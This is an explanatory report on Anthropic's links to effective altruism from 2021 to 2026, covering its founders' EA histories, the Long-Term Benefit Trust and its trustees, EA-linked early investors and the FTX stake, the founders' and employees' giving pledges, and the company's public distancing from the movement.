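# Anthropic and effective altruism, 2021 to 2026: money, people and public distance

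## What is effective altruism, and who at Anthropic came from it?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how money and careers can do the most good. It grew out of charity research and moral philosophy in the late 2000s, and reducing the risks from artificial intelligence later became one of its main causes. Anthropic is the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models. Former employees of the AI company OpenAI founded it in January 2021. EA-linked donors led its first funding rounds. It went public on 19 November 2026.

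The movement usually starts from a moral argument that the philosopher Peter Singer made in 1972. He argued that anyone who passes a shallow pond and sees a child drowning should wade in, even if it ruins their clothes. He could find no moral difference if the child is far away and can be saved by a donation. Effective altruists add the empirical claim that charities differ so widely in what they achieve per dollar that the choice of charity can matter more than the size of the gift.

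Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, two former hedge fund analysts, founded GiveWell in 2007 to act on that claim. It recommends a short list of charities by estimated impact per dollar, most of them in global health, such as distributors of malaria nets. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members publicly pledge to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities. The pledge is not legally binding, and each member chooses the recipients. The Centre for Effective Altruism, founded in 2011, runs the movement's main conferences and its discussion site, the EA Forum. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell and the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Karnofsky led it for years.

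Effective altruists became interested in AI because of how they compare causes. They ask how large a problem is, how much an extra person or dollar could do about it, and how many people already work on it. They argue that AI systems may come to exceed people in most abilities, and that if such systems pursue goals nobody intended, people could permanently lose control of them and, in the worst case, die out. With about eight billion people alive, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation, before counting anyone not yet born. Many effective altruists do count future generations, a position known as longtermism, which makes the figure enormous. In the early 2010s very few researchers worked on the problem, so additional help seemed likely to make a large difference. Critics, including some within the movement, respond that nobody can measure a one-in-a-million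 change in such a risk, and that multiplying a guess by a vast number can justify almost any project.

People who accepted the argument could see a job at an AI company as a way of doing good, if the company made the technology safer than it would otherwise have been. Effective altruists have disagreed ever since about whether any company does this.

### From OpenAI to Anthropic

Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela were among a group of early OpenAI employees who left in late 2020. They left partly because they worried that OpenAI, under its chief executive, Sam Altman, was concentrating on commercial products at the expense of safety research, according to *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025). Dario became Anthropic's chief executive and Daniela its president. The other five recognised founders are Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish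 and Christopher Olah.

Ben Mann, who helped develop the GPT-3 language model at OpenAI and has worked at Anthropic since its founding, is often named as an eighth co-founder. The company called him a co-founder as late as 14 October 2026, although Dario Amodei had spoken of seven co-founders in 2024. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) describes a footnote in the company's stock market filing that leaves Mann out of the founders' voting group, an omission that Zara Stone had reported for the San Francisco Standard. This matters for control of the company because only the seven share the founders' vote.

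### Pledges, jobs, houses and beliefs

Dario Amodei has the longest documented history with the movement. Daniela Amodei said on a podcast that her brother was a very early fan of GiveWell, in about 2007 or 2008, when the evaluator was new and had few followers. He wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog in 2010. He was also the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, which more than 10,000 people have since signed. Signing that early is good evidence of personal conviction, because the pledge then brought little prestige and few useful contacts. It is weaker evidence of his convictions in the years since, and it gave no organisation any control over how he would later run a company.

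Dario Amodei's institutional tie to effective altruism was through Open Philanthropy, which he served as a technical adviser while working at OpenAI. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher at OpenAI, was also a technical adviser. During that period both lived in a group house with Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy. Sharing a house shows only that they knew each other well, but it matters more here because Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a $30 million grant in 2017, and Karnofsky took a seat on OpenAI's board with it.

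Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, kept the OpenAI seat until 2021 and joined Anthropic in January 2025. The company did not announce the hiring; Mathews and Goldman reported it after Karnofsky updated a LinkedIn profile. As a "member of technical staff" reporting to Kaplan, the chief science officer, Karnofsky worked on safety planning for very advanced systems and helped write the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's central safety document, which sets rules for managing the dangers of increasingly powerful models. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president, and they were married before the hiring.

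Daniela Amodei's 2017 wedding website described both her and her husband as excited about effective altruism. Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee who works on Claude's character, was the 67th person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge.

Much less is on record about EA ties among the other five founders, Brown, Clark, Kaplan, McCandlish and Olah. The evidence people usually cite for the overlap (early pledges, advisory posts, the group house) concerns the Amodeis, Karnofsky and Askell. All seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, but a person can make that promise without any tie to EA. The five may have had connections that are not on record, but the available evidence does not support describing Anthropic as a company founded by seven effective altruists.

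Several early and senior employees came from EA organisations, and some employees have said publicly that they and many of their colleagues identify with the movement. No public survey or headcount shows what share of the workforce does. Anthropic has also grown a great deal since its early years, so its first recruits are a poor guide to the average employee in 2026.

### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

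EA-linked people also entered the company through the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), a body outside its management. The Trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic, and it can elect a majority of the board of directors.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Its charter gives that purpose as responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis used Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain how such a company differs from an ordinary corporation. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong owner, he explained, but his offer was so high that refusing it would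 have breached their duty to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation may consider more than shareholders' financial interests. Experts in the same report warned that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how it measures the public benefit.

Letting directors weigh the public interest gives them no incentive to do it, so Anthropic set out to create one. The company explained in its 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, that only shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors. It therefore created a new kind of shareholder. An early version, a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", had been in the investment documents since 2021. After the third large funding round, in 2023, Anthropic amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the Trust holds. The stock pays nothing, but it lets the trustees elect and remove some of the directors. The number they could elect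 was to grow over time and as the company raised money, reaching a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic must also notify the Trust of certain actions that could significantly alter the company.

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. The trustees elect their successors to one-year terms. No EA organisation has the right to nominate trustees.

The company called the arrangement an experiment. Sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders can change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority rises as the Trust's power phases in.

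By the autumn of 2026 the Trust had the right to fill four of seven board seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the discussion site LessWrong, lists the board's members as of 7 October. The Trust's directors were Reed Hastings of Netflix, the former White House official Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis. The Trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps, a software executive, resigned in May. Common shareholders had elected the two Amodeis, and preferred shareholders had elected Yasmin Razavi. With one seat empty, the Trust's directors did not have a majority. The board could split three against three, and the chief executive has the deciding vote in a tie.

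Outsiders could not check the detailed rules, because the trust agreement was not public and neither was a voting agreement that may limit whom the Trust can appoint. According to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German translation of a Wall Street Journal report, the Trust can also block important decisions. Anthropic's 2023 description mentioned only a right to be notified. As loops reads the charter, this notice presumably gives the trustees time to act through the directors they have elected, which would let them obstruct decisions indirectly.

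### The trustees since 2023

Nine people have served as trustees. For each, the table lists any EA post they held or, if they held none, any grant or advisory role that connects them to the movement.

| Trustee | Time on the Trust | Main position | EA post or other tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair) | 2023 to present | CEO, Clinton Health Access Initiative | Former managing director of GiveWell |
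| Kanika Bahl | 2023; gone by July 2026 | CEO, Evidence Action | No EA post; Evidence Action is a long-term GiveWell grantee |
| Zach Robinson | 2023; gone by July 2026 | Interim CEO, Effective Ventures US, then the legal home of several EA projects | Also CEO of the Centre for Effective Altruism from 2024 |
| Jason Matheny | 2023 to December 2023 | CEO, RAND Corporation | No EA post; earlier founded a Georgetown research centre with Open Philanthropy money |
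| Paul Christiano | 2023 to April 2024 | Founder, Alignment Research Center | Former technical adviser to Open Philanthropy |
| Richard Fontaine | June 2025 to present | CEO, Center for a New American Security | No EA post known |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January 2026 to August 2026 | Former justice, California Supreme Court | No EA post known |
| Ben Bernanke | July 2026 to present | Former chair, US Federal Reserve | No EA post known |
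| Christopher Stubbs | October 2026 to present | Astrophysicist, Harvard University | No EA post known |

Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment on 9 July. 杨's report for a Chinese financial news site, *前美联储主席伯南克加入Anthropic治理机构*, listed Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar as the other trustees at that point, so Bahl and Robinson had already left. Cuéllar left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. His move to the company the Trust oversees raises a fair question about the Trust's independence from management, though it has nothing to do with EA. After Stubbs joined, the members were Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke and Stubbs, and the fifth seat was vacant.

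### The Trust beside the founders' vote

The stock market listing made Anthropic's seven founders a second centre of power alongside the Trust. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus of 26 October, they hold a single Class F share through a jointly owned company. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of every director the Trust does not choose. The Trust fills four of the seven board seats, so the founders can decide the other three. Buyers of the ordinary Class A shares have at most 49.9% of the vote between them.

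Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a founder can give away 98% of a personal holding and keep a say in how the Class F share votes, so the founders' promised donations need not weaken their control. If most of the founders cannot agree, the share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. It lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still at the company. The Trust's Class T share has no expiry date. Once the founders' share lapses, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to a Reuters report published by KSL as *Who controls powerful AI?*. Staggered terms make a hostile takeover slower and harder.

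In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the widely read AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) went further and concluded that the founders will largely run Anthropic through their Class F share, and that together with the employees they can overrule the Trust. They cannot do so in an ordinary board election, because the Class F share has no vote on the Trust's directors and only the Trust can elect or remove them.

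Overruling must then mean changing the Trust itself. The 2023 supermajority clause provides a route, though loops found no such override in the company's pre-listing charter. Converting the Class T share into common stock needed the Trust's consent, and loops inferred that any means of dismantling the Trust must be in the unpublished trust agreement. The founders' 50.1% would fall short of a supermajority of all votes. The listing created Class E stock for staff other than the founders, with no economic value and, in Anthropic's words, a vote "only on certain limited matters", which the prospectus cover does not list. A vote on the Trust's future would be a natural use for such stock, and it would give the founders the second bloc they need. Mowshowitz's reading fits the design if it means a power to rewrite or abolish the Trust in an extreme case, but it would be wrong as an account of who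 picks the board majority from year to year.

### Did EA ever control the company through the Trust?

The case for saying so rests on the first two years. All five original trustees had some link to the movement, though Matheny's was only a past grant. From April 2024 to June 2025 only three trustees were left: Shah, a former GiveWell manager; Bahl, the head of a charity that GiveWell had long funded; and Robinson, the chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Because trustees elect their own successors, they could have kept choosing people with links to the movement indefinitely.

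The appointments those three trustees made count against the idea. They put Kreps on the board in May 2024 and Hastings in May 2025, both technology executives with no known EA post. When Kreps joined as the Trust's first appointee, Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker who had been a director since the company's early days, left, and the board lost its most direct link to an EA funder. Kreps and Hastings held two of the five seats. By October 2026, when the Trust had the right to fill four of seven seats, Shah was the only remaining trustee with a past role at an EA organisation. There is also no public evidence that the Centre for Effective Altruism, GiveWell or Open Philanthropy ever instructed a trustee.

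EA-linked trustees had influence, and they held every occupied seat on the Trust from 2023 until June 2025, but this never amounted to EA control of Anthropic. Mowshowitz, who would like the Trust to care more about AI safety, complains that it looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. Dario and Daniela Amodei, who share the founders' vote, and Karnofsky and Askell, who work for the company, have deeper EA histories than the trustees.

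## Which EA-linked funders backed Anthropic, and how does its money flow back?

Anthropic raised $704 million in its first two large funding rounds, both led by people with ties to effective altruism. The Series A raised $124 million in May 2021, and Anthropic (2021) named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the lead investor. Sam Bankman-Fried, then chief executive of the crypto exchange FTX, led the $580 million Series B in 2022, when Anthropic had about 40 staff. The table lists every backer Anthropic named in the two announcements.

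| Backer | Round | EA link |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | A (lead) and B | Long-time funder of work on extinction risks; co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute |
| Dustin Moskovitz | A | Main funder, with Cari Tuna, of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) |
| Center for Emerging Risk Research | A and B | Grantmaker with roots in the movement, later renamed Polaris Ventures; works on preventing severe suffering from new technologies |
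| James McClave | A and B | None known |
| Eric Schmidt, former CEO of Google | A | None known |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | B (lead) | Went into finance in order to donate; paid for the FTX Future Fund, which made grants to EA causes |
| Caroline Ellison | B | Active in EA from university; ran Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm |
| Nishad Singh | B | Involved in EA before joining FTX, where Singh led engineering |

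Investors got shares but little formal control. Neither announcement mentions a board seat or a veto for any investor, although some early backers have since said that Anthropic's leaders gave them assurances about frontier models. Under the Trust planned from 2021, investors would not choose all the directors. Luke Muehlhauser's seat did give Moskovitz's grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, a voice on the board until 2024. Bankman-Fried had less access than the size of the investment would suggest. Dario Amodei later told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that Anthropic had given Bankman-Fried non-voting shares and kept him off the board.

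### What happened to the FTX stake

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022, when customers rushed to withdraw their money and it emerged that FTX had lent billions of dollars of their deposits to Alameda. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. Ellison and Singh pleaded guilty and testified against him.

FTX and Alameda supplied about $500 million, or 86%, of the Series B. Their shares passed to the FTX bankruptcy estate, which had to sell FTX's assets to repay its customers and other creditors. By early 2024 the stake was just under 8% of Anthropic.

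Court filings in the Delaware bankruptcy case show that the FTX estate sold its Anthropic shares in two parts, at $30 a share. In March 2024 it agreed to sell about two thirds of them for $884 million. The largest buyer was a company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, and it bought about $500 million worth. Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried and Ellison had once worked, also bought shares. The estate sold the rest for about $452 million in a deal disclosed around the start of June, with the venture firm G Squared as the largest buyer.

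The estate therefore received about $1.3 billion for an investment of $500 million. The money went towards repaying creditors, so the largest EA-linked investment in Anthropic produced nothing for EA charities. The estate also sold early, at a price that valued Anthropic at roughly $17 billion. The stock market listing valued the company at nearly ninety times as much, though an investor who had kept the shares would have gained less than that because Anthropic issued many new ones in between.

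### Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn

In 2025, Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit that they have not named. Their spokesperson told the New York Times that they did so to avoid profiting personally, according to an Associated Press story in AsiaOne, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). The transfer removes their private financial interest but not every interest, since a nonprofit that holds Anthropic shares has more to give away when the share price rises.

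Less is public about Tallinn's holding. Forbes Kazakhstan (2026) reported on 29 November, in *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* ("How Anthropic made one of its first investors a billionaire"), that the investment had made him a billionaire. That suggests a rough minimum of $1 billion for his stake, which at the listing price was about 12 million shares, or less than a tenth of 1% of the company.

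### How later investors diluted the early ones

When a company raises money by issuing new shares, its existing investors keep the same number of shares but own a smaller percentage of the company. Anthropic had raised $141 billion this way by the time it filed for its listing, by Mowshowitz's count, and the Series A and B together make up 0.5% of that.

Amazon and Google became two of the largest outside shareholders, holding 14.6% and 13.4% of the outstanding stock respectively after the listing (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Both hold Class N shares, which carry no vote on general matters, but their contracts give them other leverage. For example, Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, according to documents filed with the prospectus (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The venture capital firms Menlo and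 Lightspeed each had a stake worth about $25 billion, or less than 2% of the company (Dina 2026, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*).

Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each in its IPO, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting options and other claims that can turn into shares. The offering raised $81.3 billion, or $107.3 billion with a private sale to corporate investors, a record according to *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever* (Stanciuc, 2026). By then the EA-linked investors of 2021 and 2022 were a minor part of the shareholder list. Much larger sums may reach EA causes from the people who work at Anthropic and from the company itself.

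### Does the founders' pledge bind them?

Dario Amodei set out the founders' promise in a January 2026 essay about AI's risks, in which he argued that people who get rich from AI have a responsibility to address its economic effects. The prospectus repeats the promise and applies the 80% to each founder's Anthropic shares.

No law or contract requires the founders to keep their pledges to give away 80%. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reported that the prospectus describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not set a timetable or named recipients, and they can give through charities, private foundations, donor-advised funds or other vehicles. Press reports often describe the pledges as covering 80% of the founders' wealth, while the prospectus refers to equity. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reported that the founders were selling $1.75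 billion of shares in the listing. The wording does not settle whether the pledges cover the proceeds, which are little more than 1% of the founders' combined holding.

People who study philanthropy disagree about how much to expect. The historian Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Transformer, an AI news outlet whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, interviewed two others for its March 2026 article *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, said that very rich people tend to give modestly at first because they are busy, but he expected Anthropic's founders to follow through eventually. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and severe critic of effective altruism, also trusted Anthropic's staff to honour most of their pledges. The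 founders' public promise puts their reputations at stake, which is some reason to expect large gifts, but charities could not enforce it in court.

### How the equity match works

Anthropic matches the shares its employees donate, which gives them a stronger incentive to give. It gives three shares for every one that early staff donate, on up to half of the employee's shares. For later recruits, it matches one for one, on up to a quarter. Canelakes reports that about half of the staff take part.

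Suppose an early employee owns 10,000 shares and donates the maximum of 5,000. Anthropic adds 15,000, so charity receives 20,000 shares, worth $1.66 million at the listing price of $83. A later recruit who also owns 10,000 shares can have at most 2,500 matched. If the recruit donates that many, Anthropic adds another 2,500, and charity receives 5,000 shares worth $415,000.

Before tax, an early employee gives up one dollar for every four that reach charity. An employee who sells the shares and keeps the cash gets no match. The offer could therefore attract someone who cares only moderately about charity, so a large matched gift is weaker evidence of commitment to effective altruism than an unmatched gift of the same size.

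Other shareholders pay for the match because Anthropic funds it with new shares instead of cash, which slightly reduces everyone else's portion of the company. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock and that the match would come to roughly $53 billion. At about $95 a share, the match is some 560 million shares, or about 3% of the company. The ratio between the two sums suggests that around two thirds of the pledged stock qualifies for the 3-to-1 rate. Anthropic's accounts record the match as an expense. Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, reported that the figures Anthropic showed prospective investors before the listing included a non-cash charge for charitable giving.

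Many of these gifts pass through donor-advised funds. The donor gives shares to the fund irrevocably and can usually claim a tax deduction that year. The fund then owns the shares, and the donor recommends grants from it later. No rule requires a minimum annual payout from these funds, so money can stay there for a long time after it has legally become charitable. Anthropic works with several providers, including Daffy. Daffy's chief executive, Adam Nash, expects AI workers to give faster than earlier generations did, though his company has a commercial interest in that prediction.

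Charities gain very little say over Anthropic from the gifts. The company matches them with non-voting Class N stock. Rijo found that two charitable shareholders have also signed irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei vote their shares.

### The Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October 2026, Anthropic announced a separate source of giving in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), committing 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The prospectus puts the contribution at 846.8 million shares. The board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises by 50% above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 listing price, so the first addition could come at about $124.50 a share.

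The fund is a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this form over a charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups, including workers displaced by AI. It ruled out using the fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political donations. The LLC form makes the fund less accountable, because a US private foundation must generally pay out about 5% of its assets a year and a company-owned LLC has no such duty. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or whom it would support, though the company has promised more detail in the coming months.

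The announcement does not direct the fund towards EA causes. Its main example, the effect of AI on jobs, is not a traditional EA priority.

### Why the published totals differ

Estimates of the windfall range from under $40 billion to more than $150 billion. They use different share prices, and some exclude the founders while others cover only them.

| Published total | Price or valuation used | What it includes |
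|---|---|---|
| $37.8 billion | $380 billion valuation, February 2026 | Founders' pledge only |
| $79.4 billion | Last private price, about $59 a share | Founders' pledge only |
| $112 billion | $83 listing price | Founders' pledge only |
| $136 billion | $83 listing price | Public Benefit Fund, employees' pledges and match |
| $144 billion | $87.64, close on 23 November | Public Benefit Fund, employees' pledges and match |
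| $156 billion | About $95, early on the first trading day | Public Benefit Fund, employees' pledges and match |

*Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the seven founders held about 1.69 billion shares in total, and *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives about 240 million each. At $83 a share, the total is worth $140 billion, and 80% of that is $112 billion. The $79.4 billion figure uses the same shares at the earlier price. Transformer’s $37.8 billion figure is based on a Forbes estimate that each founder owned 1.8% of the company.

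TechCrunch's $156 billion excludes the founders, so the two headline numbers can be added once they use the same price. At $83, they total $248 billion. The founders' pledge is about 8% of Anthropic's fully diluted shares in June 2026, the fund is 5%, and the employees' pledges with their match are just under 5%. Together they make up nearly 18%, reasonably close to the roughly 20% of its shares that Anthropic said the pledges and the fund would commit.

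Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the valuations of leading US AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended philanthropy. That is an annual figure for several companies, and its similarity to the $37.8 billion for the founders' pledge is a coincidence.

All of these totals depend on Anthropic's share price, which is volatile. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $87.64 two trading days later.

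### Promised, set aside and granted

Almost all of the $248 billion was still a promise in early December 2026. The founders can revoke their $112 billion pledge. Anthropic has put shares worth about $70 billion at the listing price into the Public Benefit Fund, but it owns the fund and could still decide how and when to use them.

Employees' gifts are closer to reaching charities, though the listing has delayed them. Most shareholders agreed not to sell for up to 180 days from 18 November, a restriction called a lockup. It ends by mid-May 2027 and may end sooner, after Anthropic reports its first-quarter results. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders' lockup lasts up to 365 days, though some of their shares may be released at around 180 days. Current and former employees had one earlier chance to sell, in February 2026, when Anthropic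 let them sell up to $6 billion of shares.

Charitable bodies already own some Anthropic stock. They include the unnamed nonprofit that received the Moskovitz and Tuna stake and the two shareholders that signed proxies to Dario Amodei. Nobody has published a total for the shares that employees have placed in donor-advised funds, so any figure for the money already set aside for charity would be a guess.

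The grants on record are small by comparison and come from the company's own budget. Canelakes reports that in November Anthropic promised Bay Area nonprofits $50 million by the end of 2027, to be paid through a donor-advised fund at the San Francisco Foundation. A food bank, the social services charity GLIDE, a winter shelter and a firefighters' toy programme shared the first $500,000. Anthropic has also committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on work, and $150 million to Claude Corps, a fellowship that places early-career workers in nonprofits. In 2026 it gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, but this is political spending rather than charity.

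### Which causes will get the money?

The first local grants, including one to a toy programme in San Francisco, look like ordinary corporate philanthropy. An effective altruist comparing charities by impact per dollar probably wouldn't choose that one. The founders' early choices may be just as varied. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that at least one of them would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for children.

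The evidence is stronger that EA causes will benefit from the founders' and employees' personal giving. Jack Clark has signed the Giving What We Can pledge, according to Transformer, which gives him, like the two Amodeis, a documented tie to the movement. Ben Mann, whom the 80% pledge does not cover, published a blog post in 2019 entitled "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". Jared Kaplan has said that he and Dario Amodei, when both were doctoral students, spent a car journey discussing how to investigate which charitable causes could do the most good. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI lab combined. That is still very few compared with the 5,300 people Anthropic employed by November, and nobody has published a breakdown of where employees intend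 to give.

Transformer expects AI safety research, political campaigns and global health to receive much of the money. Employees who let GiveWell choose would mostly fund malaria nets, medicines, vaccines and vitamin supplements. Gifts to groups that evaluate AI companies might compromise those groups. METR, one of the best-known evaluators, refuses money from AI companies and their executives.

EA organisations began to prepare well before the listing. In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, argued that if a lot of money was about to reach the charities he supported, a dollar was worth more given sooner than later, and planned donations accordingly. The FTX bankruptcy had led to the recovery of some grants from charities, but Kaufman argued that gifts of legitimately earned shares should be safe even if Anthropic later fails.

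Coefficient Giving has made the largest preparations. In October 2025 it publicly appealed for more funders of AI safety and acknowledged that it held "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding. A month later it reorganised its work into separate funds for causes including AI safety, global health and animal welfare, which outside donors can join. It seeks donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year, which many Anthropic employees could afford. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, which the Associated Press presented as part of the preparations for new AI wealth. Coefficient has directed more than $8 billion since 2014. At the listing price, the founders' pledge alone is worth about fourteen times that amount.

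## How has Anthropic described its link to the movement since FTX collapsed?

Since FTX collapsed in November 2022, Anthropic's leaders have said they share some of effective altruism's ideas but have declined the label. Their remarks are hard to prove false, but several would make a newcomer think the connection is much weaker than it is.

Anthropic's founders spoke more warmly about the movement before the collapse. In an early 2022 interview with the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that Jaan Tallinn co-founded, Daniela Amodei called her brother Dario an early fan of GiveWell. In a passage that Turing Post quotes, she said the two of them would "sit up late and talk about these ideas". Both began giving small sums to groups working on problems such as malaria. The institute's audience already cared about these subjects, which accounts for some of the warmth.

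### Why the label became costly

Sam Bankman-Fried was effective altruism's most famous donor when FTX failed. William MacAskill had encouraged him as a student to take a well-paid job and give the money away, and Bankman-Fried presented his fortune as the result of that advice. Critics therefore blamed the philosophy as well as Bankman-Fried. They argued that someone who believes money in the right hands can save enormous numbers of lives may talk himself into stealing it. Prominent effective altruists condemned the fraud and said their principles forbade it. In 2023 Time magazine reported that several of the movement's leaders had heard warnings about Bankman-Fried's conduct years earlier, which made them look careless even to some supporters.

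Four years after FTX collapsed, Shultz still called Bankman-Fried the most infamous effective altruist and accused the movement of helping rich technologists excuse their own hubris (*With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, 2026).

Anthropic was unusually exposed because Bankman-Fried had led its Series B and the FTX estate owned part of the company until 2024. It was also trying to sell Claude to large businesses and raise billions from investors with no interest in the movement. Either group could reasonably wonder how much a philosophy they associated with fraud influenced the company. Nobody has shown how much business or investment Anthropic lost as a result, if any.

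A crisis at OpenAI further damaged the movement's reputation. On 17 November 2023, about two weeks after the jury convicted Bankman-Fried, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Two of the four directors behind the decision, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to EA. Almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. Many people in the technology industry concluded that effective altruists had nearly wrecked a very valuable company because of their fears about AI.

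Some effective altruists reject that account. They point out that Adam D'Angelo, a director with no known link to the movement, also voted for the dismissal, and that any board may dismiss a chief executive it believes has misled it. Others reply that the complaints against Altman were largely about safety procedures, and that within days both sides were treating the fight as a referendum on EA and AI safety. Whichever account is right, the episode hurt the movement's reputation.

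During the crisis, OpenAI's board asked Dario Amodei to replace Altman and raised the possibility of merging the two companies. He declined both. Anthropic was then preparing to let the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of the company's board, so investors who had just watched OpenAI's directors dismiss a successful chief executive had a new reason to ask what the trustees believed.

### Dario Amodei's answer in 2023

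In July 2023, eight months after FTX collapsed, Dario Amodei said on a New York Times technology podcast that he did not consider himself an effective altruist, though he was "very sympathetic to a lot of it".

Only he can say how he saw himself, so the first half of his answer is almost impossible to refute. People often accept much of a philosophy while disliking its community or some of its conclusions, and he had signed the Giving What We Can pledge many years before. In the second half, he volunteered something he could have left out.

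A listener who knew nothing else about him would still have thought he was an outsider friendly to the movement, because he didn't mention his pledge, his advisory work for Open Philanthropy or the group house. He could have kept his denial and added one sentence about that history.

### The Wired interview of March 2025

The remarks that caused the most trouble appeared in a March 2025 Wired profile of Anthropic. Asked about effective altruism, Daniela Amodei said she was "not the expert" and did not identify with "that terminology". Her impression was that it was "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell said she had definitely met effective altruists at Anthropic, but that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization or anything".

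The ties were already in the news, because Fortune (2025) had reported Karnofsky's hiring in February.

On 30 March a user of the EA Forum published *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, a title that borrows the OpenAI board's phrase about Altman. The post compared the quotations with a long list of ties, including the founders' pledges, the trustees and the early investors. It also noted that Anthropic had hired someone to lead work on model welfare, which concerns whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. The author thought few people outside EA discussed that subject. Its other evidence was the company's first stated value, to make decisions that "maximize positive outcomes for humanity in the long run", which is very close to what a longtermist would say.

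The author objected that the Amodeis had implied there were no strong ties to effective altruism, when they could simply have said that EA principles motivate many people at Anthropic. The author did not ask them to call themselves effective altruists or ask the company to present itself as an EA organisation, but argued that if they were evasive about something so easy to check, it was harder to trust them when more was at stake.

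#### What the defenders said

One reply pointed out that the quotations came to 44 words. Wired had printed them beside its own description of the ties, including Daniela Amodei's marriage to Karnofsky and Askell's former marriage to MacAskill, so anyone who read the whole passage would have learned of the connection. The post's author answered that the journalist deserved the credit for bringing up the ties, which the two interviewees had played down. This seems right, because the context makes the article fair to its readers but doesn't show that Anthropic's leaders were forthcoming.

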